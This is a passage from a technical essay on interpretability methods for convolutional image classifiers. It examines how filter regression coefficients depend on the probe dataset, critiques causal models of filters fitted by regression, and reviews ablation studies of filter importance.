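An analyst can get different coefficients from different images, even when the filters vary independently and there are plenty of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network with two image collections and got explanations that have little in common. The network is a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two image collections, or probe datasets, are ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. In both, annotators have labelled objects and their parts.

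### A hockey arena without ice

The team's baseline method is a logistic regression (a regression for predicting categories) with a lasso penalty. It predicts the scene that the network chooses from the labelled concepts in the image, such as "dog" or "bed". The predictors are therefore human labels, not filters. For each scene, these concepts had the largest coefficients:

| Predicted scene | ADE20k | Pascal |
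|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

"Plaything" and "road" make no sense as an explanation of how a network recognises a hockey arena. But they may fairly describe the Pascal images that this network puts in that class, since it has to choose one of its 365 scenes for every picture. The collections also show the same scene differently. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

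Some of the difference may be noise. The lasso can switch between correlated predictors even within a single dataset, and Pascal may contain very few images that the network classifies as hockey arenas. Fitting the regression separately on two halves of ADE20k would have shown how much the explanations differ within one collection, but the paper does not include this comparison.

### From concepts to filters

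A concept is a label people attach to an image, and the network need not compute anything that corresponds to it. Filters are parts of the network and don't change with the images it receives, so their coefficients could in principle be more stable. Three other tests in the paper involve filters directly.

Ramaswamy's team labelled 123 filters twice with Network Dissection, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal. The method gives each filter the concept whose labelled regions best overlap the areas where the filter responds most strongly. The two collections produced very different labels for 60 filters according to the paper's main text, and for 69 according to its appendix. Filter 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The team doubts that such filters detect both concepts, because only 7 of the 69 pass the method's overlap threshold of 0.04 for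 both. But the overlap score also depends on how common a concept is in the collection. If a filter responds perfectly to both horses and pool tables, and a collection has 99 pool tables for every horse of the same size, the filter scores only 0.01 for "horse" and fails the threshold.

Another test uses concept vectors. A concept vector has one weight per filter, and the weighted sum separates images with a concept from images without it. The team fitted these vectors by logistic regression on the network's second-to-last layer, which in a ResNet-18 normally holds the means of the last 512 feature maps. This is a regression on filters, but its target is a concept label instead of the network's output. For each of 32 concepts, they used cosine similarity to compare the vector fitted on ADE20k with the one fitted on Pascal. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for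 perpendicular ones. The mean was about 0.08. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.04 away from zero, so the two sets of weights are almost unrelated. Both sets still separate images well, since an image with the concept scores higher than one without it about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

Collinearity among the 512 filters could explain part of this difference. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random example images used to fit it. Adding images would therefore reduce the sampling noise, and any remaining difference would come from the collections.

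Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each collection to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer agreed with the original on 63.7% of images for Pascal and 75.7% for ADE20k. They call such figures a strict upper bound on how much of the model the collection can explain. That seems too strong, because the original last layer is also a linear function of the same 512 means, and it reproduces the predictions perfectly. The retrained layer probably does worse because it was trained only on the winning class for each image, and some scenes are rare in each collection. A regression on the *logits* would recover the original weights from either collection, given enough images and no exact collinearity.

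### Where the dataset enters the coefficients

The least-squares coefficients are

$$b = \Sigma^{-1} c$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the map summaries and *c* lists the covariance of each summary with the output. Both are averages over the probe dataset. If the output is exactly linear, $y = w_0 + w^\top x$, then $c = \Sigma w$ and

$$b = \Sigma^{-1} \Sigma w = w$$

The dataset cancels out, provided Σ has an inverse. If the output also has a nonlinear part $r(x)$, the result is

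$$b = w + \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(x, r)$$

and the added term generally changes with the images.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state the general rule in *Models as Approximations I* that, for a fixed relation between the predictors and the average output, least-squares coefficients depend on the predictors' distribution if and only if the relation is nonlinear. Two studies of the same variables can therefore report different coefficients without contradicting each other.

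For map summaries, the relation between the means and the logit can also change, because images with the same means can have different logits. If one collection has squares where the other has scattered edges, the regression coefficients can differ even if the average logit is a linear function of the means within each collection.

### A logit that multiplies two filters

Suppose the logit for "car" is the product of two map summaries, $y = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ responds to wheels and $x_2$ to road surface, and the two vary independently. The covariance of $x_1$ with the logit is

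$$E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2] - E[x_1]^2\,E[x_2] = \mathrm{var}(x_1)\,E[x_2]$$

Because the summaries are uncorrelated, the coefficient of $x_1$ is this covariance divided by the variance of $x_1$, which equals $E[x_2]$. So the coefficient of the wheel filter is the mean of the road filter's summary, and vice versa. The next table compares a collection of indoor photographs with one of street photographs. In both, each summary has a standard deviation of 0.1.

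| | Indoor photographs | Street photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of wheel filter | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of road filter | 0.1 | 2 |
| Coefficient of wheel filter | 0.1 | 2 |
| Coefficient of road filter | 1 | 1 |
| R-squared | 0.990 | 0.998 |

The wheel filter's coefficient is 20 times larger on the street photographs, which moves the filter from last place to first, although the network is the same. Collinearity doesn't cause the change, and R-squared can't be used to detect the problem, because a product is almost linear over a narrow range. Buja and colleagues make the same point about narrow ranges in general. Switching off either filter would set the logit to zero on every image, so the two filters have equal ablation effects in both collections.

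A filter that responds only when two earlier filters are both active behaves similarly to a product of two maps, although a ReLU network doesn't usually multiply maps.

### Fixed weights, different rankings

A ranking can change even when the coefficients don't, because analysts scale them by the standard deviations of the summaries, which come from the dataset. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20k images and 12.0% of Pascal images, and chairs in 16.7% and 13.5%. Suppose a network gives a dog filter a weight of 1 and a chair filter a weight of 0.5, and each filter's summary is 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise:

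| Filter | Weight | Score on ADE20k | Score on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Chair | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The chair filter ranks first on ADE20k and the dog filter ranks first on Pascal. Both rankings are correct, because each measures how much the filters contribute to the differences between logits within its own collection.

Ridge regression changes the coefficients, even for a linear output. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) shows that ridge shrinks all coefficients by the same factor in every dataset if the penalty is proportional to the matrix of the predictors' averaged squares and products. The usual penalty, including the one Yang's team used, shrinks a filter's coefficient more in a collection where that filter's summary varies less.

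### One class at a time, or all together

Restricting the probe dataset to one class also changes the dataset. If the road filter averages 2 on photographs of cars and 0.1 on photographs of kitchens, the wheel filter's coefficient is 2 in a regression on the car photographs and 0.1 in a regression on the kitchen photographs. This could be one reason PCACE's rankings for different classes were unrelated, though noise could be another.

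Pooling classes can even reverse a sign. Suppose the logit for "boat" is 2 + 10 × hull − water, where "hull" and "water" are two map summaries, and the dataset has three street scenes and three boats:

| Images | Hull | Water | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Boats | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each class, one more unit of water lowers the logit by 1. But a regression on the water filter alone over all six images gives a coefficient of +1.14, because boat images have both more water and higher logits. This coefficient is the average of the slope between the classes (1.5) and the slope within them (−1), weighted by their shares of the variation in the water filter (24/28 and 4/28).

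Adding the hull filter to the regression flips the water filter's coefficient to the correct −1. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The network subtracts the water filter, so only the −1 predicts how the logit changes if someone changes that filter alone. Buja and colleagues don't regard the smaller regression's coefficient as biased, because they think the two regressions measure different things. That view is reasonable if the goal is only to describe a dataset.

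Sometimes a filter's coefficient has no single correct sign. If the logit is $x_1(x_2 - 1)$ instead of $x_1 x_2$, the wheel filter's coefficient is −0.9 on the indoor photographs and +1 on the street photographs. Adding the road filter as another linear term doesn't help, because the wheel filter lowers the logit in one setting and raises it in the other. The analyst needs a separate regression for each collection or a term for the product of the two filters.

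### Features that occur together in one collection

Coefficients can also depend on the dataset when the regression leaves out a filter, for example because the analyst fitted only one layer or the lasso dropped the filter. Suppose a network gives an ice filter a weight of 1 and ignores a grandstand filter. Both filters have summaries of 0 or 1, and the regression includes only the grandstand filter. Its coefficient is then the share of images with grandstands that also have ice, minus the share of images without grandstands that have ice. If these shares are 80% and 10%, the grandstand filter gets a coefficient of 0.7, even though the network ignores it. In a collection where ice is equally common with and without grandstands, it gets 0.

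Concept vectors have a similar weakness. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes how vectors for different concepts can point in similar directions because the concepts are correlated in the data.

### How stable explanations are in recent studies

Much of the recent work tests explanations on new samples from one source, which is a milder change than replacing ADE20k with Pascal. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied methods that label filters with concepts. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the probe dataset, picking images at random with replacement, and relabelled the filters of a ResNet-50 on each sample. For each filter, they built a set of labels by adding the most frequent ones until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 runs, so a filter with a stable label has only one label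 in its set. Their guarantee that the set contains the right label assumes that the images are independent draws from a single distribution, so it doesn't extend to another collection.

They also show why rare features are a problem. For one common measure of how well a filter matches a concept, the error bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept and *n* is the number of images. With the dog rates above, the 95% bound is about 0.14 for ADE20k and 0.04 for Pascal, although ADE20k has nearly twice as many images.

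Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of circuits in language models. A circuit is a small set of internal connections that carries out a task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in at least one of the circuits. The overlap averaged 0.56 when they bootstrapped the prompts, 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Measuring effects by intervention doesn't remove the variation entirely. In a small model, the effect of changing one connection, computed exactly, had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean.

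Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that circuits depend much more on wording. They computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This need not contradict the 0.80 for paraphrases, because Méloux's team compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over a similar mix of prompts can be stable without describing any of the prompts well, like the pooled coefficient of the water filter.

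Some results stay mostly the same when the images change. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between two vision models, once on real images and once on generated ones, and recovered most of the same pairs. But a pair stays the same as long as no other neuron becomes a better match, so keeping the same pairs is an easier test than keeping the same coefficients or ranks.

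### Checks for a filter ranking

An analyst can bootstrap a filter ranking by drawing images with replacement, repeating the regression and recording each filter's rank. Each draw should keep an image's summaries and output together, and should include every version of the image if the dataset contains several. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. The same threshold could apply to the set of top-ranked filters.

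Resampling whole images matters because the usual standard errors treat everything the linear formula misses as random noise of constant size. If the output is nonlinear in the summaries, the coefficients vary from sample to sample even without noise. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles districts, Buja and colleagues found that resampling whole districts lowered the t-value for industrial land use from 2.8 to 1.6.

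The bootstrap can't detect dependence on the collection. With enough indoor photographs, every resample would give the wheel filter a coefficient close to 0.1. Refitting on a second collection can show the dependence, if the coefficients differ by more than the bootstrap variation. Comparing the raw coefficients as well as the ranks helps. If only the ranks differ, the filters vary by different amounts in the two collections.

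For analysts with only one collection, Buja and colleagues propose refitting the regression several times, moving extra weight from images where a predictor is low to images where it is high. If a coefficient changes along the way, it depends on the choice of images. In the homelessness data, the coefficient for the share of minority residents went from negative to positive. They weight by the same predictor whose coefficient they examine. This would miss the problem in the product example, where the wheel filter's coefficient depends on the road filter, so an analyst should also weight by other filters or by class.

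Results by class should include the number of images in each class, since a ranking from 20 images is probably mostly noise. If the pooled and within-class signs differ, the analyst should report both.

The analyst also has to decide which population of images the explanation should cover. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the training data, and say that an explanation applies only to images from the probe dataset's distribution. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) goes further for language models and uses text generated by the model itself. Training data suit a question about what the network learned. For a tumour classifier in use at a hospital, recent scans from that hospital are a better choice, and the ranking should come with a description of the scanner, the patients, the dates and the number of scans in each class.

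## A causal model of the filters fitted by regression

An analyst normally has to switch a filter off to find out what effect that would have. To avoid this, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, fitted a causal model of the network, with one regression per filter, and switched filters off in that model instead. They wanted a method that took less work. They describe ablation as removing a component, retraining the network and testing it again, whereas they need to build the causal model only once.

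### Structural causal models and the do-notation

A structural causal model is a list of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, or parents:

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, N_i)$$

Here $PA_i$ are the parents of $X_i$, and $N_i$ is random noise. The sign := means that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the list into a graph.

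For a neural network, this graph is the wiring. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) study language models this way in *The Hydra Effect*. They point out that the analyst knows the causal model with complete certainty, down to the individual parameters, which is almost the opposite of the usual situation in causal research. The equations also need no noise terms. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the input is the network's only source of randomness and determines everything that follows.

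The intervention do(*X* = 0) replaces the equation for *X* with *X* = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a variable that records whether a light bulb is shining. Setting this variable to 0 corresponds to removing the bulb.

Setting a variable to zero differs from observing it at zero. Suppose half the images in a dataset show boats and have a "boat" logit of 8, while the other half show streets and have a logit of 0. A water filter has a summary of 1 on every boat picture and 0 on every street picture, but the network ignores it. Then

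$$E[\text{logit} \mid \text{water} = 0] = 0, \qquad E[\text{logit} \mid do(\text{water} = 0)] = 4$$

The average of 0 is taken over only the street pictures, where the filter happens to be inactive. The average of 4 is taken over all the pictures, rerun with the filter off, and it equals the average with the filter on.

### One equation per filter

Narendra's team worked with three networks trained on CIFAR-10: VGG19, ResNet-32 and the much smaller LeNet-5. They took the arrows from the wiring, so the parents of a filter are all the filters in the layer before it. They reduced each feature map to its Frobenius norm, which is another name for the L2 norm. A table of probabilities for every combination of parents was out of the question, since even 256 parents that are only on or off have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, combinations. Instead, they fitted a linear regression for each filter *j* in each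 layer *i*:

$$r^i_j \approx b_0 + \sum_k b_k\, r^{i-1}_k$$

where $r^i_j$ is the norm of the filter's map. Before fitting, they added data from interventions. They switched off a random 10% of the filters in a layer, let the network compute the later layers from what remained, and recorded the new norms.

The mean squared error, averaged over the filters, was 0.36 for VGG19, 3.4 for ResNet-32 and 22 for LeNet-5. Ridge regression gave nearly the same values. These errors are in squared units of the norms, and the paper doesn't report how much the norms vary, so an error of 22 could mean a good fit or a poor one.

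Narendra and colleagues also tried a cruder summary, a single bit per filter that is 1 unless the norm is unusually high. Random forests (a nonlinear method that averages many decision trees) predicted these bits correctly 98.7% of the time on average, yet the complete model classified images worse than random guessing, so good fits for individual filters evidently don't guarantee a good model of the network. They blame the information lost in reducing a map to one bit, which is surely part of it. The bits are also easy to predict. If norms follow a bell curve and the cut-off is one standard deviation above the mean, always guessing 1 is right 84% of the time.

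### More accurate than the network

To check the version with norms, the team classified CIFAR-10 images using only the fitted equations. The last two columns of this table, derived from the two accuracies, give the smallest and largest share of images that the causal model and the network could classify differently.

| Network | Network's accuracy | Causal model's accuracy | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
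|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4% | 46.4% |

The accuracies that Narendra and colleagues call reasonable and satisfactory measure agreement with the correct labels, but a causal model of a network should agree with the network, including its mistakes. A faithful copy of LeNet-5 would misclassify the same 29.4% of images. The fitted model misclassifies only 17%, so it is right on at least 12.4% of the images where LeNet-5 is wrong. For VGG19, the accuracies match closely, but the model and the network could still disagree on almost a fifth of the images. The share of images on which both give the same answer would have been a better check, and the team had everything it needed to compute it.

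Chaining the fitted equations for LeNet-5 from the first layer to the last gives ten linear functions of the first layer's norms, because a linear function of linear functions is linear. LeNet-5 normally has six filters in that layer. It is also hard to believe that six numbers could identify the class of 83% of the photographs when the network gets only 70.6% right from the whole picture. Perhaps each regression used the network's own norms from the previous layer instead of the predicted ones. In that case, the accuracy reflects only the last equations, not the errors that build up along the chain.

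The graph may be wrong for ResNet-32. The paper describes arrows only from one layer to the next, and a graph without the ResNet's shortcuts would omit some of each filter's causes. This may explain part of the drop from 0.924 to 0.727.

### A ranking tested only inside the model

To rank the filters, Narendra's team set one norm at a time to zero in the causal model and measured the drop in that model's accuracy. In the first layer of VGG19, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked as the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 as the least. The paper lists three of each for nine layers.

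The paper doesn't compare this ranking with ablation in the real network. It removes filters from the real networks, but in decreasing order of variance. *DifFRACT* (2026), which uses a simplified copy to explain an image generator, shows why the comparison is necessary. The effects of a perturbation inside the copy match the copy by definition, so only ablation in the original can reveal a difference between the two.

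The comparison would have taken little compute, because ablation doesn't require retraining. Checking the 54 listed filters takes 54 extra passes over the dataset. Ranking all 5,504 convolutional filters in VGG19 is also feasible with images as small as CIFAR-10's.

Variance is a poor substitute for the model's ranking. In a ReLU network, multiplying a filter's output by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change what the network computes, but it increases the filter's variance 10,000-fold. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) randomly rescaled the units of a small CIFAR-10 network and selected the half with the highest variance before and after. The two selections overlapped no more than random halves would. The causal model's ranking would not change under such rescaling if the team used ordinary least squares, because the coefficients would shrink by the same factor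 as the norms grew.

Asiaee also tests simplified models with interchange interventions, which Narendra's team did not do. Each intervention records internal values while a network processes one image and inserts them while it processes another. Asiaee does this in both the original and the simplified network and counts how often their answers agree. One kind of simplification uses regression to replace half of the 256 units in a late layer with linear functions of the other half. Its answers agreed with the original network's only 28% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that picked the units to replace at random. Yet in what appears to be the same network, the regression-based version still classified 86 to 87% of test images correctly, so a simplified model can classify accurately and still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

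### What the norms leave out

If a variable's equation is linear and the regression includes all of its parents, least squares recovers the equation, given enough images and no exact collinearity. Image content affects the variable only through its parents, so it can't confound the coefficients. In a network without shortcuts, the only parents of a layer's maps are the maps of the previous layer. But the regression uses the maps' norms instead of the maps themselves, so least squares is no longer guaranteed to recover the equation.

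Rubenstein and colleagues describe a medical version of the problem. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted each other. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind, so a diet can raise the total by raising either, with opposite effects on the disease. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes the same point about averages. The mean of two numbers rises by 1 if 1 is added to each, or if 5 is added to one and 3 is subtracted from the other, and the two changes may affect later variables differently. Setting a map's norm to 4 is ambiguous in the same way, but setting it to 0 is well defined because only an all-zero map has that norm. The intervention in Narendra's ranking is therefore well defined, but its effects still pass through the nonzero norms of later layers.

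A small example shows what happens to the coefficients. Filters A and B are in one layer and filter R is in the next. A's map is a row of four cells. R adds each pair of neighbouring cells in A's map, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if two active cells are side by side. R ignores B.

| Image | Map of A | Norm of A | Norm of B | Norm of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
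| Cells apart | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Cells together | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Regressing R's norm on the norms of A and B gives A a coefficient of 0 and B a coefficient of 1, with a perfect fit. But in the network, switching A off reduces R's response to zero on the last image, and switching B off changes nothing. The arrangement of the active cells acts as a hidden common cause. It determines R's response through A's map and is correlated with B in these images, but A's norm doesn't capture it, so the regression attributes R's response to B.

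Randomly switching filters off helps only a little if most of the data remain observational. If each filter is off in a random 10% of the rows, independently of the other, and A's norm is divided by 1.41 so that every norm is 0 or 1, the coefficients become 0.21 for A and 0.77 for B. Even with each filter off in half the rows, they are 0.46 and 0.31. The regression still uses the natural variation in B's norm, which remains correlated with the arrangement.

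Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers making causal claims about the parts of a network list their assumptions and test at least one. None of the ten papers they examined had a section for this. For Narendra's model, the list would include the assumptions that norms carry everything later layers use, that linear equations are adequate, and that the model needs arrows only between neighbouring layers. Comparing the model's predictions with the results of real ablations would test these assumptions together.

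### Direct and total effects

The total effect of a filter is the change in the output from changing the filter and letting all later filters respond. Its direct effect is the change in the output from changing the filter while holding the later filters fixed. The two effects can have opposite signs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, retells the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill could lower the risk overall even if its direct effect is to raise it.

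Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. A regression measures something else once it includes later filters. Take a chain in which an edge filter E feeds a circle filter C, which feeds a wheel filter W:

$$C = 2E + u, \qquad W = C + v, \qquad \text{logit} = 3W$$

Here *u* and *v* are contributions from other filters, which vary independently of E and of each other. Raising E by 1 raises C by 2, W by 2 and the logit by 6.

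| Filters in the regression | Coefficient of E | Coefficient of C | Coefficient of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | – | – |
| E and C | 0 | 3 | – |
| E, C and W | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Among images with the same C, those with a higher E have no higher logit on average, because E affects the logit only through C. Adding C to the regression therefore removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this overcontrol bias. The μ-lasso is exposed to this bias because it puts all layers into one regression. Narendra's model avoids it by regressing each layer only on the one before and multiplying the coefficients along the chain, which gives the correct total of 2 × 1 × 3 = 6.

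An analyst who wants the direct effect can include the later filters on purpose, but hidden causes may bias that estimate too. Suppose C = E + *d* and the logit is C + 2*d*, where *d* is some spatial detail, independent of E, that raises C's norm and also raises the logit in ways the norm doesn't capture. E has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. Regressing the logit on E alone gives the correct total of 1. When C is added, the regression fits the logit perfectly as 3C − 2E, because *d* equals C − E. E's coefficient is then −2, which matches neither effect and has the wrong sign. Cinelli and colleagues give the general form of this example, in which a variable along the chain shares a hidden cause with the outcome.

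In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath's team found that direct and total effects disagreed in most layers. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct one. When the team ablated a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. A simple case shows why regression misses such compensation. If a filter *x* equals an input *u* on every unmodified image, and a backup supplies *u* whenever *x* doesn't, the output equals *x* on all those images. The regression then fits perfectly and gives *x* a coefficient of 1, although switching *x* off doesn't change the output.

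### Labels as instruments

Economists often deal with hidden common causes by using an instrumental variable, which changes the predictor, is independent of the hidden causes and affects the outcome only through the predictor. Two-stage least squares regresses the predictor on the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the fitted values. The fitted values depend only on the instrument, so they are also independent of the hidden causes.

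*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) adapts this idea to networks that predict human concepts from an image and then predict the class from the concepts. The data are 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, in which annotators rated 312 concepts such as "green back". The surroundings sometimes mislead the annotators. For example, an annotator gave "green back" the highest rating, 1, in one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, although the average for that species is 0.12. The apparent cause was the colour of the image and its reflections.

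Their correction uses the species label as the instrument. They replace each rating with the average for the species, train a network to predict these averages from the photographs, and then predict the species from the predicted concepts. For the cormorant, the network predicts 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five predictions for 49.3% of the photographs, up from 39.5% without the correction.

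This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because species predictions would improve whether or not the correction removed any confounding. The averages depend only on the species, and 312 of them probably identify it almost uniquely, so a network that learns to predict them is close to learning the species. The synthetic experiments are more convincing, because there Bahadori and Heckerman know the true concepts. The uncorrected estimates stayed biased no matter how much data they used. The corrected estimates came closer to the truth, but they matched it exactly only when there was enough data and the hidden causes and the labels acted in perpendicular directions.

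The method assumes that the hidden context is independent of the label. This is reasonable for an odd reflection, but not for water in pictures of boats. Averaging over all boat pictures removes differences in lighting but not the water. The method also assumes that causation runs from the label to the concepts to the image, whereas in a network it runs from the image through the filters to the logit.

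### Instruments for filters

To apply the same correction to filters, we would replace each filter's summary with its class average and regress the logit on the averages. CIFAR-10's ten classes give ten distinct rows, enough to fit an intercept and nine coefficients, but a layer of VGG19 has at least 64 filters. *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables* (2022) states that, in general, a linear model needs at least as many instruments as predictors unless most of the true effects are zero.

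Even for a single filter, the label is a bad instrument, because it is related to the logit through many other filters. In the dataset of boats and streets, the classes differ by 8 in the logit and by 1 in the water filter's summary. The instrumental estimate for the water filter is therefore 8/1 = 8, although that filter has no effect on the logit.

Randomly disturbing the filter works much better. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose this for the brain of the fruit fly, where researchers know the wiring but not how strongly one neuron affects another. A laser switched on and off at random excites neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. The laser is independent of all other brain activity, so it can serve as an instrument. In a simulation of two unconnected neurons with a shared hidden input, least squares converged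 to a positive effect as the recording grew longer, while the instrumental estimate converged to the true value, zero. In practice, light often reaches many neurons at once, and any of them may then have caused the response, as Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*. In a convolutional network, researchers can avoid this problem by disturbing each filter independently.

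Narendra's team chose at random which filters to zero, so its data already contained such switches. Using them as instruments corrects the example with filters A, B and R. Switching A off lowers A's rescaled norm by 2/3 on average over the three images and R's norm by 1/3, so A's coefficient is 0.5. Switching B off never changes R, so B's coefficient is correctly 0. The instruments aren't strictly necessary here, because an analyst can set a filter to exactly zero, whereas a laser only nudges a neuron and researchers have to divide by the size of the nudge. The average drop of 1/3 in R's norm is already the effect of ablating A, and regressing R's norm on the switches, instead of on the norms of A and B, estimates it directly.

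## Filter rankings checked by removing and amplifying filters

Narendra's team tested its ranking only inside the fitted model. A stronger test is to remove or amplify filters in the real network and check whether the highly ranked ones matter more. Researchers have run this test mainly on rankings that are simpler than those from a regression, such as ranking filters by how much more strongly each responds to one class than to others. A regression uses the same recorded activations, so the results give some idea of how well activations can predict the effect of changing a filter.

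### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each filter's preference with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's highest mean activation on any class, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on the other classes scores 0.5, and a filter that responds only to cats scores 1. The team then set one feature map at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

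In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, so removing more selective filters tended to do *less* harm. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective filters may be misleading.

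Computing the correlation across all layers together probably exaggerates how negative it is. The team also found that selectivity rises with depth and that removing early filters does more damage than removing later ones. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.

### Damage to particular classes

Removing a filter can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They took an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene classes of Places and removed a filter that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing another filter lowered accuracy on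 the "waterfall" class by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

Picking the worst of 365 classes inflates these losses somewhat. Suppose removing a filter changes the outcome for 5% of each class's images, with improvements and errors equally likely. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst class would lose about 5 points by chance. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, it would lose about 10. The losses from removing the bed and waterfall filters are well beyond that.

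Zhou and colleagues also tested a marginal correlation, between each filter's activation and the predicted probability of each class. Removing filters that correlated strongly with some class tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class and less damage overall. To test whether the correlations could also predict which class suffers most, the team trained a simple classifier on the filters of three networks and applied it to the filters of two others. Its predictions were correct for 38.3% of the filters, compared with 0.3% expected from random guessing. Using selectivity instead gave 38.1%, and using overlap with labelled objects gave 38.7%. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, so these scores correspond to 196, 195 and 198 correct answers out of 512, and the differences are negligible. A marginal correlation is informative, but the class it points to is usually not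 the one that suffers most. Some of the misses may be near ties between related classes, such as bedrooms and youth hostels.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, had already scored each filter by the accuracy each class loses when the filter is removed. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer mattered most for classes such as "oboe" and "banjo", and the image patches that activated it most showed single long objects.

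In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to groups of filters. They ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class. For "ski resort", the top four filters respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Filters removed | Accuracy, ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Accuracy over 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
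|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The team ranked the filters on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on separate images, so filters that ranked high by chance don't inflate the result. Removing just the top four lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. These figures could serve as a benchmark for a ranking made by regression. If removing the 20 filters with the largest coefficients for "ski resort" also brought accuracy close to 50%, the regression would have found a set about as important as the one found by ablation.

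### Eight filters at a time

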